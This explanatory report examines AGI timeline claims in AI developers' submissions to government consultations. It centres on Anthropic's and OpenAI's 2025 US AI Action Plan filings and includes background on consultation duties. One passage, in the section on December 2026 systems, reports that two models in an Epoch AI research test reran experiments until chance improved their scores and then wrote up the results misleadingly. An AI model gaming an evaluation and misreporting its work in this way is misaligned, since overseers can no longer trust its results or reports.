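# AGI timelines in AI developers' formal submissions to government consultations

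## What a government consultation is and how a forecast enters one

An AGI timeline is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, give such estimates in interviews and essays. Some have also given them to governments in reply to consultations. A consultation is a formal invitation to comment on a policy, usually before officials have settled it, and the document an organisation files in reply is its submission. Anthropic gave a date in its 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan, but OpenAI gave none in its submission to the same consultation.

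Unlike a remark in an interview, a forecast in a consultation submission has the company's institutional approval. The government usually publishes the submissions, and readers can compare them because rival companies answer the same notice under the same rules. But a submission is also advocacy. Forecasting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company that wants officials to act quickly, while omitting dates may help one that wants officials to leave it alone.

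Companies define AGI differently, and some use the term in submissions without defining it. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", its term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for hours, days or weeks. This is a higher bar than AGI because it compares systems with the best people in a field and explicitly requires them to work unsupervised. Two companies could therefore give dates several years apart even if they expect the same progress, and companies that give the same year may still disagree.

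### What governments owe the people who answer

In the United States, whether an agency must respond to comments depends on whether it is making a rule, a regulation with the force of law. The default procedure for making one is notice and comment, described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments, typically for at least 30 days. It must review them, and it publishes its responses with the final rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step. For decades judges treated the duty to respond as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. According to Levin's essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, the Supreme Court made it a separate procedural duty about ten years ago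 in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*: an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". A company that files a forecast in a rulemaking and shows why it matters to the rule therefore has some legal leverage to get a response.

An agency issues a request for information (RFI) to gather ideas before it has drafted anything, so there is no proposal to challenge and no final rule for a court to overturn. Agencies can also issue general statements of policy without notice and comment, and the AI Action Plan was a policy document that set no binding rules for companies.

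Even where agencies must respond to comments, they often do so without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. It cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to build a record that would hold up in court. Yackee and others, by contrast, find that comments do influence agencies and that businesses get more than their share of the changes. Computational studies of large volumes of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters asked for and what the final rules contained. All of this research concerns rulemaking. Influence is even harder to establish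 for an RFI, because officials need not explain their decisions.

The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* is one of two sources of consultation duties in the United Kingdom. It is guidance to departments and has no legal force. Under it, a department should consult while a policy is at a formative stage, take the responses into account, and publish a reply within 12 weeks or explain the delay. The reply should state how many responses the department received and how they informed the policy, which is more than a US agency is required to tell people who answer an RFI.

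The courts have set stricter duties. In *Gunning*, a 1985 case against Brent council in London, the barrister Stephen Sedley proposed four requirements, which a later judgment quotes (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others*, 2023). The authority must consult while its proposals are still formative, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the results "conscientiously" into account. The Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in 2014. The title of a barristers' case note on the 2023 judgment states their limit: *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations* (Monckton Chambers, 2023). A department that asks open questions about a fast-moving technology such as AI, without a specific proposal, therefore probably owes its respondents little that a court would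 enforce.

British ministers have since turned against the practice. In March 2026 they announced a higher bar for writing new consultation duties into legislation. The UK government's press release, *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, reported that a pilot had found 131 consultation requirements in 10 pieces of legislation. A government paper, *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, restates that "there is no general duty of consultation" and that ministers should by default decide and then act. On 31 July 2026 the Cabinet Office published *Rewiring the State*, in which the government agreed to replace consultation by default with "new and modern forms of public participation". The Consultation Institute objected in *What replaces consultation by default?* (2026) that nobody had yet defined those forms. If the change goes through, there may be fewer records of what AI companies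 tell the UK government.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, runs the most standardised system, with rules set out in its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023). A call for evidence is a paper of three or four pages that describes a problem and possible ways to deal with it. If issued on its own, it stays open for four weeks. A public consultation adds a questionnaire and runs for 12 weeks. For very technical subjects, the Commission can consult selected stakeholders instead. It should publish a factual summary within eight weeks of a public consultation closing, and later a synopsis report on how far it took the views into account, but it does not have to reply to individual submissions. A company answering the questionnaire has no obvious place to forecast a date for AGI unless it also uploads a position paper, which the rules allow.

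The Commission loosened these rules in April 2026 with *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*. It said it would try to consult the public only once on each initiative, and it allowed itself to shorten the 12-week consultation period by up to six weeks when it also consults in other ways.

None of these procedures produces a representative sample of opinion. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how three governments sought comments on AI risk, found that all three relied heavily on official websites to request and collect them. In the US case, a 2024 consultation on openly released AI models, there was little sign of outreach beyond speeches and formal channels. This approach favours organisations with staff who watch for consultation notices, including every frontier developer.

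### What does not count as a submission

Submissions are easily confused with other company statements, such as press releases and blog posts. A company addresses these to the public rather than to officials, publishes them when it chooses, and may use them to summarise a submission in stronger or weaker words than the text it filed.

Testimony goes to legislators, who can ask for a forecast directly. In the United States, a witness before a Senate committee reads a prepared statement and then answers questions, so the witness may give a date because a senator pressed for one. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach treats the hearings as a place where they built narratives about AI's past, present and future impact. Forecasts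 come naturally in that setting, whereas a submission on, say, procurement rules includes one only if someone decides to add it.

Written evidence to a parliamentary committee is the document most similar to a consultation submission, because it is also signed and sent in reply to a public call. But it goes to Parliament, whose committees scrutinise the government and do not make its policy. When a minister publishes a response to a consultation, the minister is not replying to evidence that a company sent to a committee.

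### The AI Action Plan docket

The fullest set of submissions from AI companies is in the docket, or official file, of the consultation on President Trump's AI action plan. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, gave his advisers 180 days to submit a plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Like most such orders, it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so respondents could not sue over how officials treated their ideas. The 180 days ended on 22 July, and the White House published the plan the next day.

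The National Science Foundation issued the invitation to comment, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 February, with a deadline of 15 March. Each organisation could send one response of at most 15 pages. The notice listed about twenty possible topics, from chips and energy to export controls, and encouraged respondents to suggest "concrete AI policy actions". The list did not include when AGI might arrive. Respondents could raise any relevant AI topic, so a company could volunteer a date, but a company that gave none was not avoiding a question.

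On 24 April the government published the responses. The docket page, run by the federal computing research office NITRD, holds 10,068 of them after the removal of duplicates and irrelevant messages, so more were submitted. Ten days after the deadline, Lima-Strong (2025) had reported over 8,000 in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*. The White House announcement gives the comment period as seven weeks, but by the dates in the notice it was a little over five. Seven weeks is roughly the time between the executive order and the deadline.

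Few of the 10,068 responses came from companies that build frontier models. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) ran all the responses through a language model and excluded 485 for lack of policy content. They gave each remaining response two labels from a set of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". They also read 45 selected responses more closely, including those from 16 large technology companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A company can hold any of the six worldviews with or without a view on when AGI will come, so any forecast dates have to come from the submissions themselves.

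The notice required every respondent to state that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution", so officials could copy a company's sentence into the plan without crediting the company. If a company's request matches the final plan, the company may have influenced it, but other respondents may have asked for the same thing, or officials may have wanted it from the start. Tran and colleagues cite a similar caution from Carpenter, a scholar of regulation, that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself show that the group captured the regulator.

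The same statement required respondents to confirm that the document contained no confidential or proprietary information. A developer's best evidence about the near future is probably the performance of its unreleased models, which it could not include. The dates in the docket may therefore come with less supporting evidence than the developer had internally.

### Reading a forecast in a submission

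A timeline claim is any statement about when AI of a given capability will or could exist. Readers can ask five questions to determine what a company has committed itself to by making one.

1. What capability does the company name? "AGI", "powerful AI" and "transformative systems" may be three different things, or one thing under three names.
2. What date does it give? This may be a year, a range, or something as loose as "this decade".
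3. How strongly does it word the claim? If a company writes that a system "will" exist by 2032 and 2032 passes without one, the company was wrong. "We expect" claims that the date is more likely than not, without saying by how much. "Could arrive as soon as 2032" gives only an early edge of what the company thinks possible, and an arrival in 2050 would not contradict it.
4. What evidence does it offer? A company might cite benchmark results, a trend in computing power or published research, or it might cite nothing. Tran and colleagues, working from 2,664 comments in 40 US dockets on AI, found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters once they held length constant, so a bare forecast would not be out of character.
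5. Which requests depend on it? The test is to cross out the forecast and see whether the case for the request still stands. A plea to train government inspectors within 18 months leans heavily on a near date. A plea for one national privacy law hardly needs a date at all.

The last of these takes the most judgement. Companies rarely write "we ask for this because of that date", so readers have to infer the connection from where the forecast appears and what follows it.

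Timeline claims also differ in form. These four lines are inventions, and no company wrote them:

- A date: "We expect software that can run a research laboratory by 2034."
- An approach without a date: "Machines with human-level judgement are drawing near, and agencies should prepare."
- A deadline set by a rival country: "Our chief competitor abroad means to lead this industry by 2035, so permits must move faster."
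- No claim: "Agencies should adopt a single standard contract for buying AI software."

The rival's deadline is the one most likely to mislead, because it includes a year and a quick search would count it as a forecast. The year, 2035, is another government's target for industrial leadership. The company has taken no position on what AI will be able to do by then, and it could write the same sentence whether it believed AGI was five years away or fifty. Citing a rival's plan lets a company convey urgency without having to defend a prediction of its own.

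A submission that gives no date for AGI is harder to interpret. The company may have no settled view, or may have one but think it irrelevant to a paper about permits and procurement. It may also not want to alarm the officials it is asking for lighter regulation. Readers cannot tell which from the submission alone, but it does show that the company, with 15 pages and a free choice of topics, did not think a date would help its case enough to include one.

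## Anthropic's submission to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to the AI Action Plan notice on 6 March 2025. In its ten-page submission, Anthropic (2025) made six groups of requests, three about national security and three about prosperity. On the first page, before the requests, it predicted that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration", meaning before President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029.

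### What Anthropic meant by powerful AI

Anthropic listed four properties of powerful AI:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a very capable employee would.
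- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The Nobel standard is imprecise. There is no Nobel Prize in computer science, mathematics or engineering, and biologists win theirs in medicine or chemistry. Anthropic also did not say how many disciplines count as "most". Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide that number, and what Nobel-level ability means in fields without their own prize.

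The list comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five months earlier with a stricter definition. In the essay, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and does its digital work better than the most capable humans, and its developer can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a critique from November 2025, reprints much of this definition. Anthropic left the copies and the speed out of the filing's four properties but kept Amodei's summary, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which makes little sense without them. A single slow, expensive system could therefore meet the filing's definition but fall well short of the essay's.

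### Four wordings of the date

Anthropic also published a web announcement summarising the filing. Between them, the essay, the filing and the announcement word the date in four ways.

| Text | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest, perhaps "much longer" | "could" |
| Anthropic's filing, first page | before 20 January 2029 | "will be built" |
| Anthropic's filing, after the definition | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "could emerge" |
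| Anthropic's web announcement | "late 2026 or early 2027" | "we expect" |

"Could emerge as soon as" introduces an earliest plausible date, while "we expect" introduces an expected one. The earliest plausible date is when the probability that powerful AI exists reaches some small value, such as 5% or 10%. The expected date, in the everyday sense, is when that probability reaches 50%. In an invented example, a forecaster who gives powerful AI a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032 can honestly write both that it "could emerge as soon as 2027" and that "we expect it around 2032". "Could" also leaves the probability open, since a forecaster who gives 2027 a 10% chance and one who gives it 60% can both use the word.

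The first page of the filing narrows this down. If powerful AI cannot plausibly arrive before November 2026 and will almost certainly arrive before 20 January 2029, nearly all the probability falls within 27 months. If that probability is spread evenly, it reaches 50% in December 2027. The even spread is a simplification, and the calculation assumes that Anthropic used "powerful AI" on the first page in the sense it defines afterwards. On this reading, the filing implies an expected date about a year later than the one in the announcement.

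Anthropic also misattributed the date in its announcement. It introduced the sentence with "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes in 'Machines of Loving Grace'", but Amodei had given 2026 as an early possibility and had warned that it could take much longer. Anthropic was more careful in the filing, where it attributed the date to "current research trajectories", without specifying which, and cited the essay only for a fuller discussion. In the announcement it did offer some evidence, the greater capability and autonomy of its new model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code, but neither document includes measurements.

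Critics have mostly held Anthropic to the stronger wording. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, quoted the "we expect" sentence as part of Anthropic's recommendations to the White House science office, although that sentence appears only in the announcement. It noted that Anthropic and Amodei sometimes wrote "expect" and sometimes "could". Because Anthropic gave no probability, Redwood Research assumed they meant about 50% by early 2027, and gave its own estimate as about 6%.

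On those figures, the arrival of powerful AI by early 2027 would favour Anthropic's forecast over Redwood's by more than 8 to 1. Non-arrival would favour Redwood's by only 1.9 to 1, because it was 94% likely on Redwood's view and 50% likely on Anthropic's. If Anthropic meant only a 10% chance of arrival, which "could" allows, non-arrival would hardly distinguish the two forecasts.

### Which requests need the forecast

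Most of Anthropic's requests do not depend on the dates in its submission. A later section covers which requests the government adopted.

The first group concerned government testing of AI models for threats to national security. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department that was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to develop security evaluations with AI companies. To run these evaluations, the government would need classified computers and a team with expertise in both AI and national security. In the accompanying text, Anthropic also wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "like Anthropic" should be required to test for them.

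Anthropic's evidence came from existing models. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had also tested whether R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, would refuse questions about making biological weapons. R1 answered most of them, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic acknowledged that R1 did not itself have capabilities that directly threatened national security. The submission does not give the number of questions or results for other models, so readers cannot tell how unusual R1 was. The request does not depend on the forecast, because an official who thought powerful AI was twenty years away would still have reason to test models like these. A near date makes the request more urgent, since hiring specialists and getting them security clearances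 takes time.

The requests on export controls depend more on the forecast. Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. Generating text quickly also helps with training, because developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

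Two more requests built on the AI diffusion rule, the January 2025 export rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Buyers in the middle tier could order fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence review, and these orders did not count towards the country's cap. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because of the smuggling risk, since thirty orders just under the limit would total about 51,000 chips. It also proposed that any country at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the US government before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require the country to align its export controls with US ones, guard against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.

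Export controls delay China's progress in AI, and the value of that delay depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it is two years away, a two-year delay could decide which country has it first. If it is twenty years away, Chinese companies have time to develop their own chips, and controls may encourage them to. The case for restricting the H20 therefore relies on powerful AI arriving soon, while the case for the enforcement budget does not, because any export rule needs enforcing. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the controls, since they would hold back Chinese competitors.

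Anthropic's main security concern for AI laboratories was the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone who stole them would get the benefit of chips that the export controls were supposed to deny. Anthropic proposed classified channels between companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new NIST standards for the computer clusters that train and run models. It said leading models were already worth billions of dollars, so the case for these measures does not depend on its timeline forecast. The exception is a proposed government study of the security that "highly agentic" models, which act with little supervision, might need. Because the study concerns future systems, it is more urgent if they are expected soon.

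The procurement recommendations depend least on Anthropic's forecast, because the models of March 2025 could already do some of the work involved. Anthropic wanted the administration to find every place where federal employees process text, images, audio or video and to add AI to that work. It suggested starting with large programmes, such as tax processing and veterans' health care. It also proposed a group drawn from the Defense Department and the intelligence community to recommend changes to purchasing rules. Anthropic listed government agencies among its customers and stood to sell more of its models if the government adopted these recommendations.

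On economic monitoring, Anthropic mostly asked for better statistics. It wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI use to its time-use survey and to ask businesses which tasks they use AI for. It also wanted the White House to track how investment in computing power relates to economic growth. Such data would be useful at any pace of progress, but collecting it is more urgent if AGI is near, because statisticians need a baseline from before AI changes the economy.

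Anthropic's request for a study of the tax base depends more heavily on powerful AI. The federal government raises most of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. Unlike today's office software, powerful AI might erode that revenue by replacing a large share of paid work. If officials expected such systems in 2050, they could reasonably postpone the study.

### The energy arithmetic

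The energy target also depends on a near-term forecast, but of electricity demand rather than AI capabilities. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would require linked computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It extended this estimate to "all leading AI developers" and concluded that the United States would need tens of additional gigawatts within three years. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027.

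The 50-gigawatt target can be written as 50 = 5n + s, where n is the number of developers training such a model at the same time and s is all other demand, mainly the power to run finished models for customers. Anthropic gave only the 50 and the 5. With five developers (say Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), training takes 25 gigawatts and leaves 25 for everything else. Training alone would reach 50 only if ten American developers each ran a five-gigawatt cluster. Anthropic wrote that running models would take "substantial power" but did not say how much, so it gave no estimate for about half of the target.

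Anthropic also did not show how it arrived at five gigawatts, though the projection has some authority because the company plans such clusters itself. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, five gigawatts would run about 3.3 million H100s. They would cost about $78 billion at roughly $23,500 each, the price implied by the filing's own figures. Newer chips would change both numbers, but the projection assumes that investors will pay for something on this scale, for one company, within about two years.

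The step from five gigawatts to "tens" is sound if at least four developers train at that scale at the same time, in the United States, and need new power plants rather than spare capacity on the existing grid. The dates also differ slightly, since the three-year need runs to March 2028 but the target falls in 2027. Even with a deadline at the end of 2027, the country would have had to add about 1.5 gigawatts a month for AI alone to reach the target of 50. Running continuously, 50 gigawatts would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, about a tenth of US electricity consumption.

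The electricity target depends on a forecast of the size of training runs, not on when a model will match a Nobel Prize winner. The country would still need the electricity if developers kept building larger clusters but powerful AI slipped to 2035, and it would need less if someone built powerful AI on a small cluster in 2027. The forecast still looks ambitious. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for Google's AI chips that it expected to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online during 2026. It had projected that training a single model would require five gigawatts by 2027, and a company also needs capacity to serve its customers.

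### The forecast against the systems of December 2026

The period that Anthropic named has now begun. The evidence for its four properties is uneven and is strongest in mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the proof in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). In theoretical computer science, an OpenAI system established how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers must grow with their size, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Few living researchers have produced comparable results. It would be hard to argue that the best systems fall short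 of the filing's intellectual standard in these two fields.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of research that requires experiments. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match the human method. One good machine learning paper is far below the standard of a Nobel Prize, so this is fairly strong evidence that the tested models did not meet the definition in their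 own developers' field.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found a similar gap. AI agents had six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable work and were poor at abandoning approaches that weren't working.

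One result seems to contradict this. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems and had them design the experiments while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human expert, with an efficiency gain equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Sherburn supplied the problems, so models may now be very good at choosing the next experiment for a given question and still poor at choosing the question or recognising an inadequate answer.

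Evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits that explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models therefore meet the intellectual criterion in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but not across most disciplines. A Nobel-level result in biology or engineering usually has to hold up in physical tests, unlike a proof.

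The ability to navigate digital interfaces is the easiest property to accept as met. In October 2024, Anthropic began offering a version of Claude that could move a cursor, click and type, and some other developers' models accept audio and video. The filing requires only that the system can navigate these interfaces, so the property is largely met under that wording. Amodei's essay requires the system to do so better than the most capable humans.

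The criterion of working autonomously for days has been partly met. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Proof is an unusually favourable case because software can check every step and show the agents their errors.

METR's time horizon, a broader measure, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, puts it at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. In late 2025 Redwood Research had extended the trend to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, so progress was ahead of the sceptics' baseline.

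These are benchmark tasks, though, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Anthropic also wrote that powerful AI would behave like "a highly capable employee". Epoch AI tested almost exactly that by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the two leading models in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch sets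 for its employees. Current systems can work for days, but they cannot yet do an ordinary professional job unsupervised.

Control of physical equipment is also partly met. More than a year before the filing, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) showed a narrow form of it, in which a system built on GPT-4 planned chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. But running a few reactions on equipment that people have prepared is much easier than operating whatever equipment a laboratory or factory contains, and Anthropic did not say which it meant.

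The best reason to think the remaining gaps might close by the end of 2027 is that AI is speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and his co-authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Its arrival would not by itself satisfy all four properties, but it could bring the rest much closer.

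The estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Google reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of these thresholds by late 2027.

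Anthropic's statements set different deadlines for powerful AI. The announcement's expected date passes in spring 2027, and Redwood Research proposes to count the prediction as wrong if AI systems still clearly cannot automate AI research at the start of July. The filing's window runs to 31 December 2027, but because it says "could", a miss would not strictly contradict it. Amodei was still using this kind of wording in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported him as writing that powerful AI might come within one to two years. Of the filing's statements about when powerful AI will arrive, only the unqualified prediction that it will come during this Administration, which ends on 20 January 2029, can turn out false.

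## OpenAI's submission to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

OpenAI responded to the AI Action Plan notice on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic, and used all fifteen pages that the notice allowed. The company's vice president for global affairs signed the filing (Lehane, 2025). It made requests about export policy, copyright, infrastructure, government use of AI, and a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield companies from state laws. OpenAI wrote that the American AI industry "approaches" AGI, but it neither dated nor defined AGI. Its claim therefore cannot be checked in a particular year, whereas Anthropic's could be shown to be wrong in 2029.

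The term AGI appears four times, all on the first three pages and never among the requests. Twice OpenAI wrote that AGI is getting closer, but the word "approaches" doesn't indicate when it will arrive. In the other two mentions, which concern AGI's benefits, OpenAI wrote that people should be free to use it and that it will create a "flywheel" of freedom, productivity and innovation.

OpenAI's submission left out a definition of AGI, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a rough one a month earlier. His blog post, *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), called AGI "a weakly defined term" for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In a footnote, Altman said he did not mean to change the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. A formal statement about AGI might therefore have had commercial consequences, which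 could explain the omission, or OpenAI may have thought a definition unnecessary. Altman was more specific about dates in public, as a later section shows.

OpenAI's web announcement (2025) was even vaguer than its submission. It repeated the sentence about the freedom to benefit from AGI but replaced "AGI" with "AI as it advances" and left out 2030. Anthropic, by contrast, had worded its date more strongly in its announcement than in its filing.

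### A deadline borrowed from China

OpenAI mentioned 2030 twice in the filing, describing the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as "determined to overtake us by 2030" and later as determined to become the global leader by then. The first mention is in a sentence that also refers to AGI approaching, so a hurried reader could mistake 2030 for the predicted date of AGI. OpenAI cited no source for the year, but it probably comes from the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which set 2030 as the date for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation.

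The deadline gives officials a date by which the United States could lose its lead, but it is not OpenAI's own forecast. The CCP's determination to overtake the United States by the end of 2030 could be real whether or not China succeeds. If China fails, OpenAI can credit the policies it asked for, and if China succeeds, OpenAI can say it warned officials.

China is unlikely to meet the deadline in computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips made by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, have roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. They expect export controls to keep Huawei from catching up by 2030. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data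 center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) project that Horinger will stay far behind until at least 2028.

The gap is smaller in buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China against 56 in the United States. That is 43% of the American total, but a gigawatt supports less computing when the chips are less efficient. China is building power plants quickly, which could narrow the gap further, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so Huawei's output understates how many chips they have.

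Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier in AI models despite its shortage of chips. OpenAI did not define "overtake", and a Chinese lead by 2030 in models or their use is much harder to rule out than one in computing power.

OpenAI cited DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. It rated R1's reasoning as at best on par with several American models. A single release cannot show that a gap is narrowing, because that requires measuring the gap at least twice. OpenAI also warned that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, that Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data, and that DeepSeek's models more readily explain identity fraud and intellectual property theft. The warning about user data applies to DeepSeek's own service, since people who download R1 and run it on their own computers need not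 send DeepSeek anything.

### Why the scaling principles do not give a date

OpenAI offered three "scaling principles" about AI progress. It took two of them almost word for word from Altman's post, and the third is new in the filing. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this, citing research showing that benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of computing power until they near the maximum.

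To turn the principle into a date, a forecaster needs to know K, the multiple of current resources that AGI requires, and g, the factor by which resources grow each year. The wait in years is then log K ÷ log g. OpenAI gave neither number, so the values below are invented.

| Yearly growth in resources | Years until AGI if it needs 1,000 times current resources | Years until AGI if it needs 1,000,000 times |
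|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 20 |
| 4 times | 5 | 10 |
| 10 times | 3 | 6 |

Counting from 2025, AGI arrives between 2028 and 2045 in these six cases, all of which fit the principle equally well. The growth must also be exponential, because a developer that increased its budget each year by the amount of its current budget would need 999 years to reach 1,000 times current resources.

Under a logarithmic law, each step in intelligence costs far more than the last, which on its own would discourage investors. OpenAI countered that it believed the economic value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", but gave no evidence for this. If so, each step would eventually be worth more than its rising cost. This argument supports continued spending but does not indicate when AGI will arrive.

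### Falling prices

The second principle is that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. OpenAI's example was the price per token (a word fragment that models read or write), which fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over the 16 months from March 2023 to July 2024, that is about 43-fold a year (150^(12/16) ≈ 43), much faster than the principle's tenfold.

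OpenAI also seems to have named the wrong model, an apparent error that was already in Altman's post. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50 at its release, a fivefold fall. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024, cost $0.26, a 144-fold fall from GPT-4. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists input prices of $30 for GPT-4, $5 for GPT-4o and $0.15 for GPT-4o mini, which are 6-fold and 200-fold falls. GPT-4o mini beat the original GPT-4 in rankings based on users' preferences but scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the two were only roughly equal in capability.

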